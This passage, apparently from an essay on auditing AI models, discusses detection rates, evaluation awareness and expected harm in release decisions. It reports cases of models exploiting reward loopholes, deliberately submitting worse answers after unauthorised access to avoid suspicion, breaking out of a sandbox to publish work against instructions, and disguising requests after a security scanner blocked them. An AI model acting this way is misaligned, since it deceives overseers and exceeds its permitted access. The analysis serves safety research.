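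However, the 80% depends on developers knowing what to look for. Suppose they have tests for five of the ten dangerous kinds and a 90% chance of finding each, but nobody has thought of the other five, and the chance of finding each of those is only 10%. On average, they would miss five dangerous kinds, and 90% of those would be kinds nobody had thought of. Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of open and covert racism fits this pattern.

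A harmful disposition that shows up often should get noticed. If a model deleted users' files in one of every 10,000 responses, a service with a billion responses a day would delete files 100,000 times a day. This is a good reason to doubt that widely used models have dispositions that show up often, cause obvious harm and are easy to trace to the model. It doesn't rule out dispositions that rarely show up, or that lead to harmful responses that look reasonable.

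### Why detection rates don't carry over

Suppose ten audits of a model find nothing dangerous. How reassuring this is depends on the chance that each audit would have found a dangerous disposition if there was one. In AuditBench, an agent using ordinary chat found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. If the same figure applied here and the audits were independent, all ten would miss a real disposition only 1.2% of the time. A developer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had one could lower that estimate to about 0.14%. But if each audit had a 1% chance of finding it, the estimate should fall only to 9.1%.

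Several reasons suggest a figure nearer 1% for some dispositions. A disposition may appear only in circumstances that a test never creates, whereas a verbal habit can appear in almost any conversation. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment, a model that always copied suggestions that were right 90% of the time would have scored 90%, so a tester who saw only its score could easily have concluded that it was good at arithmetic. The researchers had to give it wrong suggestions to expose the habit.

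A disposition may also look like an improvement. GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, pleased the users who tried it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments with loopholes, which language models learned to exploit instead of doing the tasks properly. Standard performance monitoring can easily miss these exploits, presumably because successful ones raise the scores that developers are watching.

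A model may also conceal a disposition, whereas there is no reason to expect it to conceal a verbal habit. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a capable model might recognise a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples of this, a model identified the stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. In another, a model said it should choose the users' preference because graders would reward that.

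Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos describes a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic could read this reasoning, but models don't always write their reasoning down. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

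Evaluation awareness also breaks the assumption that the ten audits are independent. If a model recognises all ten as tests and behaves well in each, the other nine clean results add no evidence beyond the first. Planting more verbal habits to measure recall wouldn't reveal this dependence.

### Failures that appeared only in long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model showed some serious behaviour that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

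In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to keep it off the internet, then published its work. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised part of its request after a security scanner blocked it.

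OpenAI's account is about failures that the evaluations missed, so it doesn't show how many others they had caught, and we can't conclude that their recall was zero. It does show that their recall was very low for behaviour that emerges only after long, repeated attempts. Shorter tests had been more adequate for earlier models, which gave up when they met such obstacles. If a model never breaks out in less than half an hour, a million ten-minute tests, or 19 years of work, would find no cases. The rule of three would then give a very low upper limit on the rate of breakouts, but that limit wouldn't apply to longer runs.

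These failures were also fairly easy to recognise once they happened. The submission was public, and in the other case the model told the user that it was getting around the scanner. A model that concealed its actions could have gone undetected for longer under the same monitoring.

OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was low-severity. This is encouraging, but the test only measured how well the safeguards catch kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about. The company acknowledges that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

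### Expected harm and the decision to release

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate the expected harm from its artifacts. That harm depends on how often each kind of artifact appears and how severe it is, so the number of kinds is a poor guide to it.

Suppose a model gives a billion responses a day and has 300 verbal habits. Each habit appears in one of every 1,000 responses and wastes a tenth of a cent of the reader's time. The model also has one dangerous disposition, which shows up in one of every 100 million responses and does $100,000 of damage each time, perhaps by destroying a company's records.

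| | Kinds | Appearances per day | Harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal habits | 300 | 300 million | $300,000 |
| Dangerous disposition | 1 | 10 | $1,000,000 |

Removing all 300 habits would eliminate more than 99% of the kinds of artifact but only 23% of the harm, because the one disposition accounts for the other 77%.

Testing has the opposite bias. In a random sample of a million responses, each verbal habit would appear about 1,000 times, while the disposition would have only a 1% chance of appearing at all. If it didn't appear, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its frequency at three in a million. At a billion responses a day and $100,000 per occurrence, it could still cause up to $300 million in damage a day, so the sample wouldn't be enough to justify release.

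The developer also doesn't know whether the disposition exists. If the chance is 5%, its expected cost is $50,000 a day, less than that of the verbal habits. If each case did $10 million of damage instead, the expected cost would be $5 million a day. The decision therefore depends heavily on how harmful the worst plausible dispositions are, which a list of verbal habits doesn't help the developer estimate. For irreparable harm, an average may be the wrong measure anyway, because many good days can't make up for one disaster.

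Developers can reduce this harm without finding every disposition. A model with no access to a company's records can't destroy them, whatever dispositions it learned in training. In the example, a safeguard that blocked nine in ten attempts to destroy records would cut the expected damage from $1 million a day to $100,000. The safeguard would have to detect the destructive action, but developers wouldn't have to know which disposition had caused it or how many others the model had.
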